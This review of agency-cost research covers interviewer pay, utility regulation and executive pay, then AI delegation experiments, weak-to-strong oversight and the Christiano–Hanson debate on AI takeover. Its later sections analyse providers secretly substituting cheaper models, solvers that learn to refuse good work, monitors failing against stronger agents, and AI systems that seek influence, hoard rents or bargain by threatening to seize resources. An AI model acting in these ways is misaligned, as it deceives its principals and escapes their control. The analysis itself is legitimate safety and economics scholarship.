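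D'Haultfœuille and Février (2020), in *The provision of wage incentives*, applied this method to Insee, the French national statistical office. Insee paid its interviewers a base rate of €4.60 to €4.70 per household, plus a bonus for each completed interview. The bonus rose from about €20.20 in 2002 to €22.90 in 2003, and the average response rate among families rose from 79.8% to 83.1%. D'Haultfœuille and Février compared only families because families are easier to find at home and the 2003 survey contained more of them. They found no sign that the higher bonus had attracted better interviewers.

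To value each interview, they assumed that Insee had chosen the most profitable bonus it could while paying everyone the same rate. This implies that an interview was worth about €111 to Insee in 2003.

| What Insee knows and pays | Response rate | Insee keeps per household | Share of first best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees each interviewer's costs, best contract | 99% | €103 | 100% |
| Does not see costs, best contract | 93% | €81 | 78% |
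| Does not see costs, same bonus for everyone | 83% | €68 | 66% |

Insee loses 22% of the first best to hidden knowledge and another 12% by using a simple contract. The earlier screening example gives the same 22% loss for a project worth 1 whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to about 0.36. Only the least efficient interviewers, about 4% of the total, would have been better off under the best contract than under the simple one.

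Hidden action costs Insee almost nothing. It would have gained only 0.004% if it could have paid each interviewer for the response rate she aimed at instead of the rate she got. The model assumes that interviewers do not mind risk, and Insee can count completed interviews exactly, so paying for completed interviews works nearly as well as paying for effort.

Insee knew some of what the model treats as hidden. It knew that Paris was difficult, with a response rate of 74.7% compared with 84.3% elsewhere, but paid the same bonus everywhere. It may also have known which interviewers were good, since they had worked there for more than ten years on average. The 22% is therefore the cost of not using information about interviewers, whether or not Insee had it.

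The first best is also the least certain figure in the table. A single change in the bonus only places limits on the cost curve, so D'Haultfœuille and Février had to choose a formula for the rest, and they picked the one that best fitted those limits. Full information would raise the response rate to 99%, far above the average in the data, and the estimated cost of reaching that rate depends on the formula.

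Losses can be larger in other workplaces. D'Haultfœuille and Février compare their results with those of Ferrall and Shearer (1999), who used a copper mine's payroll records and found that private information caused an efficiency loss of 33%. The loss from simple contracts was about 50% at the mine, compared with 16% of what the best contract would have earned at Insee. D'Haultfœuille and Février also cite Miravete (2007), who estimated the loss from simple pricing at only 3%.

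### Utilities and transport

In early work on regulated firms, Wolak (1994) applied Baron and Myerson's model to Californian water companies and found that a model with hidden costs explained their behaviour better than one without. This approach infers a firm's hidden cost from its price and output by assuming that the regulator has already chosen the best possible rule, so it cannot show how much a better rule would gain.

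Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002) instead used the contracts that French cities had signed with bus operators. Some contracts reimbursed the operator's costs and others paid a fixed sum. Only a fixed sum rewards operators for saving money, so comparing costs under the two types of contract helps show how much operators' effort reduces costs.

Abito (2019), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation*, studied American electricity companies, whose incentive to control costs changes over time. State commissions have traditionally set these companies' prices to cover their costs. In the year of a price review, a company has reason to let its costs rise, because higher costs bring a higher price. Between reviews the price is fixed, and the company keeps any savings. Using data from 1988 to 1999, Abito found that fuel efficiency was more than 4% lower in review years, all else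 equal.

The method assumes that companies make no more than a minimum effort in review years, so their costs in those years reflect their inherent efficiency. The drop in costs afterwards shows how much they save when saving is profitable, and hence how burdensome they find the effort. The estimates could be wrong if companies ask for a review just when they expect costs to rise for other reasons. Abito read the summaries of about 50 reviews and found that most concerned the company's capital or its permitted return, and also adjusted the estimates for this kind of timing. The sample is small, as only 26 companies had two completed reviews in the period.

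Abito estimates that society would have gained $686 million a year, equivalent to an 11% cut in electricity prices, if regulators had used Laffont and Tirole's best menu. A much simpler menu would have achieved at least 65% of that gain. This menu lets companies choose between a fixed price and full reimbursement, and sets the fixed price low enough that inefficient companies prefer reimbursement. The estimated costs have a long tail of very inefficient companies, and a fixed price high enough to cover their costs would give all the others large rents. Reimbursing the inefficient companies lets the regulator set a lower fixed price.

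The $686 million reflects the failings of the existing rule much more than the unavoidable cost of hidden knowledge. Sulphur dioxide emissions give a rough idea of how much of the problem a better contract can solve, because efficient plants burn less coal and can cut pollution more cheaply. In Abito's simulations, which assume a tax of $100 per ton, emissions would be 5.88 million tons a year if companies made no effort and 4.21 million in the first best. Actual emissions were 5.46 million tons, about a quarter of the way from the worst case to the first best. The best menu would take them almost nine-tenths of the way, leaving emissions 5% above the first best because of what the regulator could not know. Most of the excess pollution therefore came from a contract that reimbursed costs.

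Emissions figures do not include the rents that efficient companies would still receive under the best menu, so the public's share of the gains would be lower than nine-tenths.

### Executive pay

The studies of interviewers and electricity companies covered periods too short to show whether agency costs grow as work becomes more complex, but records of executive pay go back much further. The agency cost in executive pay is mostly a risk premium. Shareholders cannot see whether a chief executive is running the company for their benefit, so they tie pay to the share price, which also depends on luck. Suppose an executive would be equally happy with a guaranteed $3 million or a package that is equally likely to pay $1 million or $7 million. The second option costs shareholders $4 million on average. The extra $1 million is a cost of hidden action, but it leaves the executive no better off than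 the safe salary would.

Researchers estimate this premium from how strongly pay moves with company results and how much executives dislike risk. Margiotta and Miller (2000) found in *Managerial Compensation and the Cost of Moral Hazard* that shareholders would lose far more if managers had no incentives than they spend on providing them.

In *Has Moral Hazard Become a More Important Factor in Managerial Compensation?*, Gayle and Miller (2009) asked whether this cost had grown. They compared two periods spanning 60 years, over which pay became higher and more variable. Growth in company size largely explained the change. Conflicts between shareholders and managers are more damaging in a large company, so shareholders tie pay more closely to results. The premium that large companies pay over small ones to attract managers also grew.

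The cost of motivating a manager can grow with company size and still shrink as a share of the loss it prevents. Suppose a badly motivated manager would waste 5% of a company's value. In a company worth $1 billion, spending $1 million to prevent that $50 million loss uses up 2% of the benefit. In a company worth $100 billion, the loss would be $5 billion, and spending $20 million to prevent it would use up only 0.4%. Rising executive pay is therefore compatible with Hanson's guess that rents grow no faster than the value of the work.

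Gayle and Miller's explanation is an alternative to Biais and Landier's prediction that agents choose increasingly complex work and collect larger rents from it. Size and complexity are hard to separate, since large companies also tend to be complex. But if size alone accounts for most of the increase in pay, complexity can account for only a smaller part.

### Pay in finance

Finance fits the complexity prediction better. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) covers 1909 to 2006. Until 1990, finance workers earned about as much as other people with the same education. By 2006 they earned 50% more, and top executives in finance earned 250% more than executives elsewhere. Finance jobs were complex and well paid before 1940 and again after 1985, but not in between.

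A 2009 version of the paper attributed 30% to 50% of the pay gap between finance and other private industries to rents. In the published version, greater earnings risk explains about half of the increase in the average pay premium in finance, and changes in firm size explain about a fifth of the premium for executives. If risk accounts for 25 of the 50 percentage points of the increase, rents could account for at most the other 25, and for less if finance also attracted people more talented than their education shows.

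This evidence is weaker than Insee's. Philippon and Reshef did not estimate what the work cost the people doing it, so their rent is whatever pay other factors don't explain. Complexity and pay also both rose after deregulation, which might have raised pay in other ways, such as by increasing demand for skill.

Between 1940 and 1985, tight regulation kept finance simpler and the industry's pay advantage largely disappeared, which counts against the idea that complexity and rents can only rise. Pay records cannot show whether clients also lost good investments because finance stayed simple.

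### Principals who never delegated

In these markets, the agents are only moderately better informed than their principals. Insee knows roughly how difficult interviewing is, an electricity regulator sees every fuel bill, and a home seller can look up what the house next door sold for. A principal who chooses the contract well can therefore expect to keep most of the gain, and the choice of contract may matter as much as the hidden knowledge. Better contracts would have recovered about a third of Insee's total loss and removed most of the electricity companies' excess emissions.

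Where researchers could compare different information gaps, a wider gap usually meant a larger loss. Doctors in irrelevant specialties got treatment much like anyone else's, and agents' premiums were larger where public records were poor. But these comparisons involve small differences in knowledge, such as that between a pediatrician and a lawyer, and give no basis for extrapolating to a client who understands almost nothing of what the agent does.

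The record also leaves out principals who decided delegating was not worth it. A researcher who saw only the signed contracts for the low-value project in the first example would find no rent and miss the loss of a quarter of the first best.

Several of the best studies avoid this problem only because the principal could not do without the agent. A woman in labour needs someone to deliver the baby, and a state needs electricity. Insee could have cancelled a survey, but the estimates assume that it wanted every interviewer to take part. The pay records do not include companies that dropped a line of business because they could not supervise it, or investors who kept their money out of funds they did not understand.

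The bias can be large even if the studies are accurate. Suppose that agency costs would use up from 0% to 200% of the gain from delegating, with every value equally likely, and that principals delegate only if the cost is below 100%. Those who delegate lose 50% of the gain on average. Those who refuse lose all of it, so the true average loss is 75%. If agents became harder to supervise and the range widened to 0% to 400%, the average loss among those who still delegated would remain 50%, while the true average would rise to 87.5%. Measured costs could therefore stay the same while the true loss grew. To detect this, researchers would have to count the work that principals stopped delegating, as well as what they paid for the work they still delegated.

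## Experiments with AI models as agents

When a business delegates work to a language model, it pays the provider that runs the model, and the model gets nothing. In most current research that applies contract theory to AI, the agent is therefore the provider, and any rent is the provider's profit. A smaller group of experiments treats the model as the agent by giving it payoffs in a game or rewards in training. A provider has costs, can turn down a contract and keeps what it earns. It is much less clear that any of this applies to a model.

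### Buyers who cannot see which model they are using

A buyer who pays for an expensive model sees only the text that comes back, so the provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) ask how to pay a provider when checking quality properly is expensive. Under their contract, the buyer first looks at a free but crude signal, such as the length of the answer. Depending on that signal, the buyer either pays at once or orders a closer inspection and bases the payment on the result. The provider knows these terms when it chooses a model, and no payment can be negative.

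Saig and colleagues first worked out the best contract for AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts. Judges compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The provider can use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. GPT-4o costs the provider about half a cent per answer, roughly 17 times as much as GPT-4o Mini, and beats the comparison answer 54% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4o Mini. They assume a winning answer is worth $2 to the buyer and a human judgement costs $0.30.

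Under the best contract, the buyer pays 3 cents for any answer of at least 250 characters without inspecting it. The buyer has someone judge the shorter answers, which make up 11% of GPT-4o's output, and pays 47 cents for each winner. These terms make GPT-4o the provider's best choice. The buyer keeps $1.00 per question on average, 14% more than under the best contract that does not adapt to the first signal.

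By the paper's figures, the provider receives about 5 cents per answer, of which about 4.6 cents is rent. That is almost ten times the provider's cost but only 4% of the first best. Inspection uses up another 3%. As hidden-action theory predicts, the rent is close to what the provider could earn under the same contract by substituting a cheaper model. Without inspection, the buyer's best choice would be GPT-4o Mini, which is worth about $0.88 to the buyer and leaves the provider almost no rent. In this case, inspection makes the better model worth paying for, which raises the provider's rent and also benefits the buyer.

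The rent usually falls when the buyer would want the best model anyway. Saig and colleagues study this case with SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects. GPT-5 fixed 65% of 500 bugs, and GPT-5 mini fixed 60% at an eighth of the cost (18 in the paper's units, compared with 140). Suppose the buyer tests the fixes for a few randomly chosen bugs and pays only if they all work, which is the cheapest way to motivate a risk-neutral provider to use GPT-5. If each test costs 125, as in one of the paper's calculations, the buyer faces these costs:

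| Bugs tested | Chance that the provider gets paid | Provider's rent | Spending on tests | Buyer's total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 1,390 | 125 | 1,656 |
| 3 | 27% | 413 | 375 | 928 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 76 | 1,250 | 1,467 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 11 | 2,500 | 2,651 |

More tests reduce the rent towards zero, but beyond three or four, the extra tests cost more than they save. Saig and colleagues find the same general pattern when they enlarge the second round of tests in their two-stage contract, apart from a jump where the best inspection rule changes. The cheapest design they found starts with 3 tests and adds 17 more after certain results.

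The contracts with the lowest rents are hard to use. In the last row, the provider gets paid about once in 5,500 batches and receives more than 800,000 each time, so a risk-averse provider would refuse. The cost of inspection can also use up the whole gain, even if no one earns a rent. In another of the paper's examples, good work is worth 2 and costs 1, and telling it from bad work requires an inspection that costs 1. The buyer gains nothing whether or not it inspects.

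Saig and colleagues calculated how a profit-maximising provider would respond, using benchmark scores, list prices and an assumed value for good answers; no actual provider took part. When they resampled the AlpacaEval prompts, the two-stage contract beat the simpler ones about 90% of the time. They warn that a provider could tune its model to produce answers of whatever length the contract rewards.

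### Paying for accuracy

If the buyer can measure accuracy cheaply, it can pay a commission on results and ignore how the agent produces them. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study an agent that privately chooses both a model and how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model may use. The agent pays for the tokens. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens, but at a slowing rate, towards a ceiling that depends on the model.

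They measured these curves for pairs of open models. On a set of maths problems, the ceiling was 50% for a small Llama model and 82% for a larger one, which they assumed cost four times as much per token. An agent on a low commission uses the small model and switches to the large one when its commission reaches about 37%. If the buyer could see which model the agent used, a commission of 23% would be best. By the paper's formulas, the buyer would then keep 79% of the first best and the agent would earn a rent of 7%. When the buyer cannot see the model and has to offer 37%, the agent's rent rises to 23%. The buyer still keeps 72%, because the higher commission also leads the agent to use more tokens, which reduces the distortion.

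When the agent has only one model and no start-up costs, the buyer's share of the first best depends only on the smallest commission at which the agent will do any work. The best commission is the square root of that minimum, as in Carroll's model of unknown options.

| Smallest commission at which the agent works | Best commission | Buyer keeps | Agent's rent | Gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
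| 25% | 50% | 62% | 19% | 19% |
| 1% | 10% | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1% |

The smallest workable commission falls when tokens get cheaper, accuracy becomes more valuable, or the model gets better. In this setting, a more capable agent therefore leaves the buyer with a larger share of the gain, provided the buyer can see how accurate the work is at no cost.

Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory with simple programs that learned by trial and error which model and token budget to use. The programs generally switched models at commissions within 10 to 15% of the predicted ones. The researchers set the prices themselves, in most cases so that a switch would occur, so the percentages are weak evidence about real markets. When they asked a much stronger language model to make the choices instead, it generally picked the right model but not the right number of tokens.

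### Whether models respond to contracts

Researchers have also had language models play both principal and agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) cites principal–agent games that Phelps and Ranson ran with language models in 2023. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a later experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in which some models chose contracts and others chose how much costly effort to make. The models tended to choose contracts with enforceable incentives over arrangements based on trust, and their behavior came closer to the theoretical predictions when they deliberated for longer.

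In the experiments described earlier, people often refused unequal deals, so principals had to pay more than theory predicted. A model that follows the theory more closely might be cheaper to hire. But a model that can work out what a self-interested player would do in a game may not need any payment to do a real job well.

Su proposes a test of whether an agent's conduct responds to its contract. The principal changes one term of the contract on randomly chosen tasks and measures the effect on the value the principal gets per unit of cost. If a 1% change in a term has no effect, that term is not an incentive, whatever its label. Su argues that a real incentive must change what the agent can do or what it receives, whereas a promise in the instructions changes only what the agent believes.

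Su tested two language models on the same 60 office tasks under four sets of conditions, for 240 runs. Half the runs included a message telling the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The smaller model completed 90% of the tasks without the message and 87% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. When Su sent the valuable tasks to the larger model with a bigger token budget, and allowed a second attempt after any failure, the success rate rose to 100% at almost five times the cost.

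The lack of response to the message fits Kolt's doubt that incentives can influence AI agents, but it is weak evidence. The models solved nearly all the tasks of three of the four kinds, so only 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement. The promised bonus also did not exist. The improvement to 100% came from better resources and a second attempt, so it does not show that any model worked harder. Su also found no clear effect of larger bonuses in a computer simulation, but Su's equations determine how the simulated agents respond.

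Programs that learn from their own payoffs respond more clearly. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), Sreenivas and Larson study two such programs, neither of them a language model. One moves around a grid collecting apples but sees only the area near it. The other sees the whole grid but can only give advice, for which it can take a share of the first program's score. The table shows average scores when both programs are rewarded for apples.

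| How much of the grid the buyer sees | Buyer's score without advice | With free advice | After paying for advice | Usual price of advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About a tenth | −21 | 54 | 6 | At least 80% of its score |
| About half | 12 | 54 | 20 | 60% of its score |

The seller learned to charge more when the buyer could see less, because such a buyer had a worse alternative. The buyer with poorer sight still gained 27 points from paying for advice, while the one with better sight gained 8. A commission can take at most the buyer's whole score, so a buyer that would score −21 without advice gains from good advice even if the seller takes the entire score. A flat fee might have let the seller take most of that gain as well.

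A commission also improved the advice when the two programs' aims differed. When the buyer had poor sight and the seller valued diamonds as much as apples, charging for advice cut the diamonds the buyer collected from 45 to 23 and raised the apples from 53 to 59. But the buyer's score fell from 33 to 6 because it paid most of its earnings to the seller. The seller makes the offer here, whereas the less-informed side makes it in most of the earlier models, so the seller's high earnings reflect bargaining power as well as knowledge.

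### An auditor that also needs a reason to work

A developer that uses a second model to check the first has to motivate the checker too. The earlier results on audits assumed that the principal commits in advance to a rate of auditing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses a game in which the auditor decides for itself whether a check is worthwhile.

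One model, the solver, either does its job properly or misbehaves, and it gains something extra from misbehaving. It gets a high reward if the auditor approves its work or does not check it, and a low one if the auditor catches it misbehaving. The solver has no preference between the two when

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / difference between the two rewards.

If the auditor checked more often than this, the solver would always behave, leaving the auditor no reason to check. If the auditor checked less often, the solver would always misbehave, and every check would be worthwhile. So in equilibrium, both vary their behaviour.

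Suppose the gain from misbehaving is 1 and the difference between the rewards is 4, so the audit rate is 25%. The auditor gains 5 for catching misconduct, loses 1 for each audit, and loses another 3 if the audited work is good. It therefore gains a net 4 from auditing bad work and loses 4 from auditing good work, so it is willing to audit some work and skip the rest only if half the work is bad.

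| Change to the rewards | Audit rate | Share of work that is bad | Share of work that is bad and not audited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| Difference between the solver's rewards doubled to 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 44% |
| Auditor's reward for a catch raised from 5 to 13 | 25% | 25% | 19% |

A heavier penalty for the solver does not change the amount of misconduct, but more of it goes undetected because the auditor checks less often. Misconduct falls when auditing becomes more rewarding or less costly for the auditor.

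Models in training may never settle at these rates, because their behaviour changes gradually and each keeps adjusting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a separate program to change both models' rewards during training. It tries eight sets of rewards and increasingly favours those that give the principal the best results on fresh problems. The principal scores a correct solution that the auditor does not flag at 1, a caught mistake at 0.5, a refusal to answer at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed mistake at −1.

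Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small model for writing code. The solver writes a program or declines to answer, and the auditor may write a test to expose a fault in the program. Every incorrect program counts as a hallucination. On problems held back from training, the solver hallucinated 61.9% of the time at the start of training and 28.6% at the end. The best comparison method, which kept one set of rewards throughout, ended at 59.8%, so changing the rewards cut hallucinations by 52%. A solver trained without an auditor ended at 62.2%. On a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the method's rate was 56.8%, 32% lower than the 84% for a fixed reward based only on whether the answer was right.

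The solver trained with changing rewards achieved part of this improvement by refusing to answer. On LiveCodeBench, it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with the fixed reward, and it scored lower on the principal's scale than the original, untrained model. The method thus reduced bad work partly by giving up good work, which is a distortion. In a separate test, a solver trained alone and rewarded for refusing learned to refuse almost everything. Each method had only one full training run, so chance may explain part of the differences.

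### Training rewards as payment

A training reward can serve one of a payment's two functions, satisfying the incentive constraint by making good work score higher than the alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" in this sense when training makes it more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. Azar and Micali made the same point about their prover.

A training reward does not transfer anything from the principal to the agent. A developer can raise the reward from 1 to 100 at no expense. The model cannot keep the reward or refuse to be trained, so the developer has no participation constraint to satisfy. The reward is therefore not a rent, however large it is. The developer's costs come from checking the work and from losing the useful work that the model learns to avoid. In the solver–auditor experiment, these costs included the extra computing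 for the auditor and the refusals.

A developer that can set any reward or penalty without giving anything up is like a principal whose agent isn't protected by limited liability, so the developer can get full effort without leaving the agent a rent. But if bad work regularly passes the developer's checks, larger rewards will strengthen the wrong behaviour.

### Wider gaps between agent and overseer

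Checks become less reliable when the agent is much more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures this with four games in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. It rates the systems in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage has an expected score of about 91%. With a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded about half the time in a debating game and less than 15% of the time in the other three. Success rates were lower still with stronger systems.

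The formula for the price of good work shows how much this could matter when someone has to pay the agent. Suppose careful work costs the agent 1 and passes inspection 90% of the time. If the overseer catches careless work 52% of the time, the agent's rent is 1.1. If it catches 14%, the rent is 21.5. If it catches 10%, careful and careless work pass equally often, so no bonus will secure careful work. The games did not involve payment, and winning one is different from catching careless work, so these figures only illustrate how sharply the rent can rise.

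The evaluation group METR has tested oversight on more ordinary tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes work in which one model reviewed another's actions and flagged any sign that the other was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

METR has reported that the abilities that models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A commission on accuracy works only where the buyer can measure accuracy, so such contracts may become less useful for the work of the most capable models.

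## The argument over AI: would rents stay modest?

A buyer who cannot measure good work cannot pay for it directly, and an AI system trained on what people can measure may not do what they want. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a scenario centred on this problem, in which people gradually lose control of the future to systems they chose to use. AI researchers and economists have argued over the scenario since.

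Part of the trouble is that AI systems learn to pursue goals more easily when the results are easy to measure. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and seeing which work. It is harder for a system to learn to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can score the result quickly enough for the system to learn from it. Companies would therefore pursue profit by manipulating their customers, and police forces would reduce complaints instead of crime. People would correct each measure as it failed, until the arrangement became too complex for them to correct.

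Christiano also thought that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well in training, because a high score is a good way to gain influence, so training would not weed it out. It might then behave well until people could no longer recover from many such systems failing at once. In the comments on the post, Christiano said that this was not his median outcome and that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

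### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the scenario seemed to require AI agents to take so much that people would end up worse off than before. He knew of nothing in agency research to support this. He guessed that rents would grow roughly in step with the value of the work. This is a reasonable starting point but not a general result. It can hold in screening theory but fails in Biais and Landier's model of agents who choose complex work.

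Hanson also pointed out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so "infinitely smart", and still find modest rents. Christiano replied that the principal in those models is infinitely smart too. Perfect reasoning also helps an agent little when its only options are careful and careless work. And a principal that knows every option and can decline to hire anyone never expects to do worse than if it had not delegated. These models therefore exclude Christiano's outcome by assumption. Rents in them are also not always modest, since the principal kept only 13% of the first best in the earlier long-tailed example.

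Christiano thought most economists would treat greater intelligence as a form of better information. Hanson disagreed, because only certain kinds of information create rents, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort, and he saw no reason why smarter agents would have much more of it. He is right that an agent earns no rent from knowing more chemistry, for example, unless the chemistry affects the cost of its work or what it can do unseen. But an intelligent agent may also be better at making careless work look careful, which raises what it must be paid to do good work.

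For his final argument, Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers. He thought it far from obvious that abler ministers would leave the child worse off, and suspected the child would do better. Christiano replied that the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter ministers, because the child has to rely more on ministers to keep up. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which two competitors both lose when the available agents become more capable.

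Suppose, as a simple model, that two kingdoms compete over territory worth 100. If both or neither have a brilliant adviser, they split it equally. If only one has such an adviser, that kingdom gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each adviser takes 25 from the kingdom it serves.

| | Rival has no adviser | Rival has an adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kingdom without an adviser keeps | 50 | 20 |
| Kingdom with an adviser keeps | 55 | 25 |

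Each kingdom gains 5 by hiring, whatever the other does, so both hire and each ends up with 25 instead of 50. An economist who studied either contract alone would conclude that the adviser was worth the money. This supports Christiano's point, but the loss comes from the contest between the kingdoms. The loss would be the same if the work cost each adviser 25 and neither adviser earned any rent.

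### Whether anyone can enforce the contract

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered Hanson with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III deposed the young Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find limited agency problems because they study places where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals. He did not think people could count on institutions to punish a powerful AI system.

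Hanson replied that a few examples don't show that smarter agents cause larger problems on average, and that plenty of research on agency does not assume enforceable contracts. One of Armstrong's readers said that many adult rulers also lost their thrones to their ministers, so the useful comparison is how often child and adult rulers did. If children fared no worse than adults, the gap in ability between ruler and minister might matter little.

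Armstrong's examples are therefore weak evidence about intelligence, but they show that a minister who can take the throne does not need to earn it through rents, a possibility that models of pay usually leave out.

Carlier and Davidson, who reviewed the dispute in 2020, thought contracts might remain enforceable while AI systems were about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems did the enforcing. They also reported the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that people would stop using AI systems that they could not hold to their contracts. That would limit the damage from failures that people notice early and can reverse. But a country that gave up AI might fall behind its rivals, as in the example of the two kingdoms. Christiano had warned that if people became good at stopping small failures, they might see no medium-sized ones before a failure too large to undo.

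Repeated dealings can sometimes enforce an agreement without a court, because a party that cheats loses future business. Carlier and Davidson doubted that this would restrain an AI system too powerful for the police and the army to control. Such a system might gain little from continued trade with people if it could copy itself or coerce them instead.

### How ordinary rents could add up

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high rents, and he said it did not. AI agents could earn ordinary-sized rents and use them later to gain influence. If an employee saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the employer's loss is enormous, but no measure of agency rents would include it. Hanson's argument about the size of rents therefore misses much of what Christiano feared, although Carlier and Davidson conceded that Christiano's original wording made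 Hanson's reading reasonable.

Whether AI agents would earn even ordinary rents is less certain. Wei Dai, whose comment led Carlier and Davidson to soften their claim, was right that imperfect monitoring need not produce rents if the agent can bear large enough losses. But an AI system that starts with no property could not pay a fine, so if it worked for pay, limited liability would probably protect it from such losses.

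Modest rents can still change who owns most of the wealth. Suppose people start with wealth of 100, which earns 5% a year with the help of AI agents. Each year the agents keep a tenth of this income as rent, invest it at the same 5%, and spend nothing. People spend half of what is left and save the rest. After about 70 years, the agents own half of all wealth.

By then people are almost five times as rich as when they started, so whether they have lost anything depends on what they value. Hanson has compared living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in, where the main concern is whether the locals respect your property. Christiano cares more about people's share of influence over the future. He also doubts their property would be safe, particularly in space, where property rights are weak.

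The calculation holds only if AI systems can own and keep things. Today a model's provider collects the payment. Hanson noted that slaves' earnings above subsistence mostly went to their owners, and AI systems' earnings could likewise go to theirs. Carlier and Davidson added that a system switched off after each task could not easily carry rents from one task to the next. But a system might gain influence without money, by diverting computing time to its own purposes or persuading people to help it.

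### Options the principal has not thought of

Carlier and Davidson distinguished Christiano's scenario from an older one, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a very capable system does something disastrous that its designers never considered. In an example they cited from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it invents a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

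Most models of agency assume that the principal knows everything the agent might do, so they cannot show how likely such accidents are. A few models include an unaware principal, such as an employer who does not know that a worker can raise short-term results at the expense of later profits. The worker does this, and the employer suffers. Carlier and Davidson thought this outcome followed too directly from the assumptions to teach much.

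Hanson objected that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If models that leave out this unawareness explained real contracts badly, economists would have good reason to include it. He also pointed out that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions.

Suppose a principal expects to keep 14 from hiring an agent, but the agent may have an unlisted option that it would prefer and that would cause the principal a loss of 1,000. Hiring the agent is a mistake if the chance that this option exists is above about 1.4%. Agency theory can provide that threshold, but the principal also needs to know the chance itself, which depends on chemistry, computer security and how the agent's aims came about. Robust contracts avoid part of this problem because they are designed for the worst case, but they offer no guarantee once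 the possible harm is too large.

Carlier and Davidson gave two more general reasons for doubt. They searched extensively and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that small changes in assumptions greatly change the results, and concluded that no single answer can be given for how large AI agents' rents would be. Hanson called this a standard complaint that people could make about any theory. He also denied calling the research strong evidence against high rents. He had said only that the burden of argument "should lie on those say this case is radically different".

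That is fair for a claim that rents will take an unusually large share, since agency theory covers the question in detail, but less fair for a claim about principals who are much less capable than their agents. Hanson cited 234,000 papers that mention principals and agents, but the lack of a reported problem in them is weak evidence if almost none of that research tested for one. Hanson also argued that even a severe problem would not be worth working on so long before anyone knew the details. That argument is much weaker now that companies sell AI agents and researchers can test them.

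### What an agent could get by refusing

Carlier and Davidson suggested that the closest precedents might be rulers killed by their own guards. A ruler has to pay a guard enough to compete with what the guard could gain by turning on him. Similarly, an AI system able to seize resources would have an outside option that its principal would have to match.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of seizing something that it values at 1,000, and loses nothing if it fails. The principal must offer it at least 10 to cooperate. If the agent's chance is 20%, the offer must be at least 200. If its cooperation is then worth only 100 to the principal, the principal would do better not to use the agent.

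The agent would demand 200 even if the principal could see its costs, aims and every action, so none of the 200 is an information rent. An audit or a better test would not reduce the amount it demands unless it also made the seizure less likely to succeed. Competition would help only if another agent had a weaker outside option. To reduce the amount, the principal has to make seizure harder or failure worse for the agent. If the agent lost 150 by failing, for example, its outside option would fall from 200 to 80, and a deal would become possible.

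The result changes if the principal can no longer switch the agent off. Suppose a refusal leads to an attempted seizure, which would cost the principal 1,000 if it succeeded. Refusing to pay then costs the principal 200 on average, plus the 100 it would have gained from cooperation, so it would pay up to 300. A deal is now possible at any price from 200 to 300. At a price of 200, the principal is 100 worse off than if it had never built the agent. In this example better agents leave people worse off, which Hanson doubted could happen. This is because the principal has lost the choice not to delegate, which standard models take for granted.

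An agent may settle for much less if it has diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose seizure would bring it 1,000 units, and it needs four times as many units to be twice as well off. A 20% chance of getting all 1,000 is then worth the same to it as a guaranteed 40.

| Chance that seizure succeeds | Lowest price if every unit is worth the same | Lowest price with diminishing returns |
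| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 |

With diminishing returns, the principal can pay the agent with a 20% chance of success and still keep 60 of the 100. Caution also lowers the payment needed, because a cautious agent will give up some of its average gain to avoid a gamble. This discount shrinks as success becomes more likely, because the agent has less risk to avoid. An agent whose goal requires a very large amount of resources might not accept a small payment.

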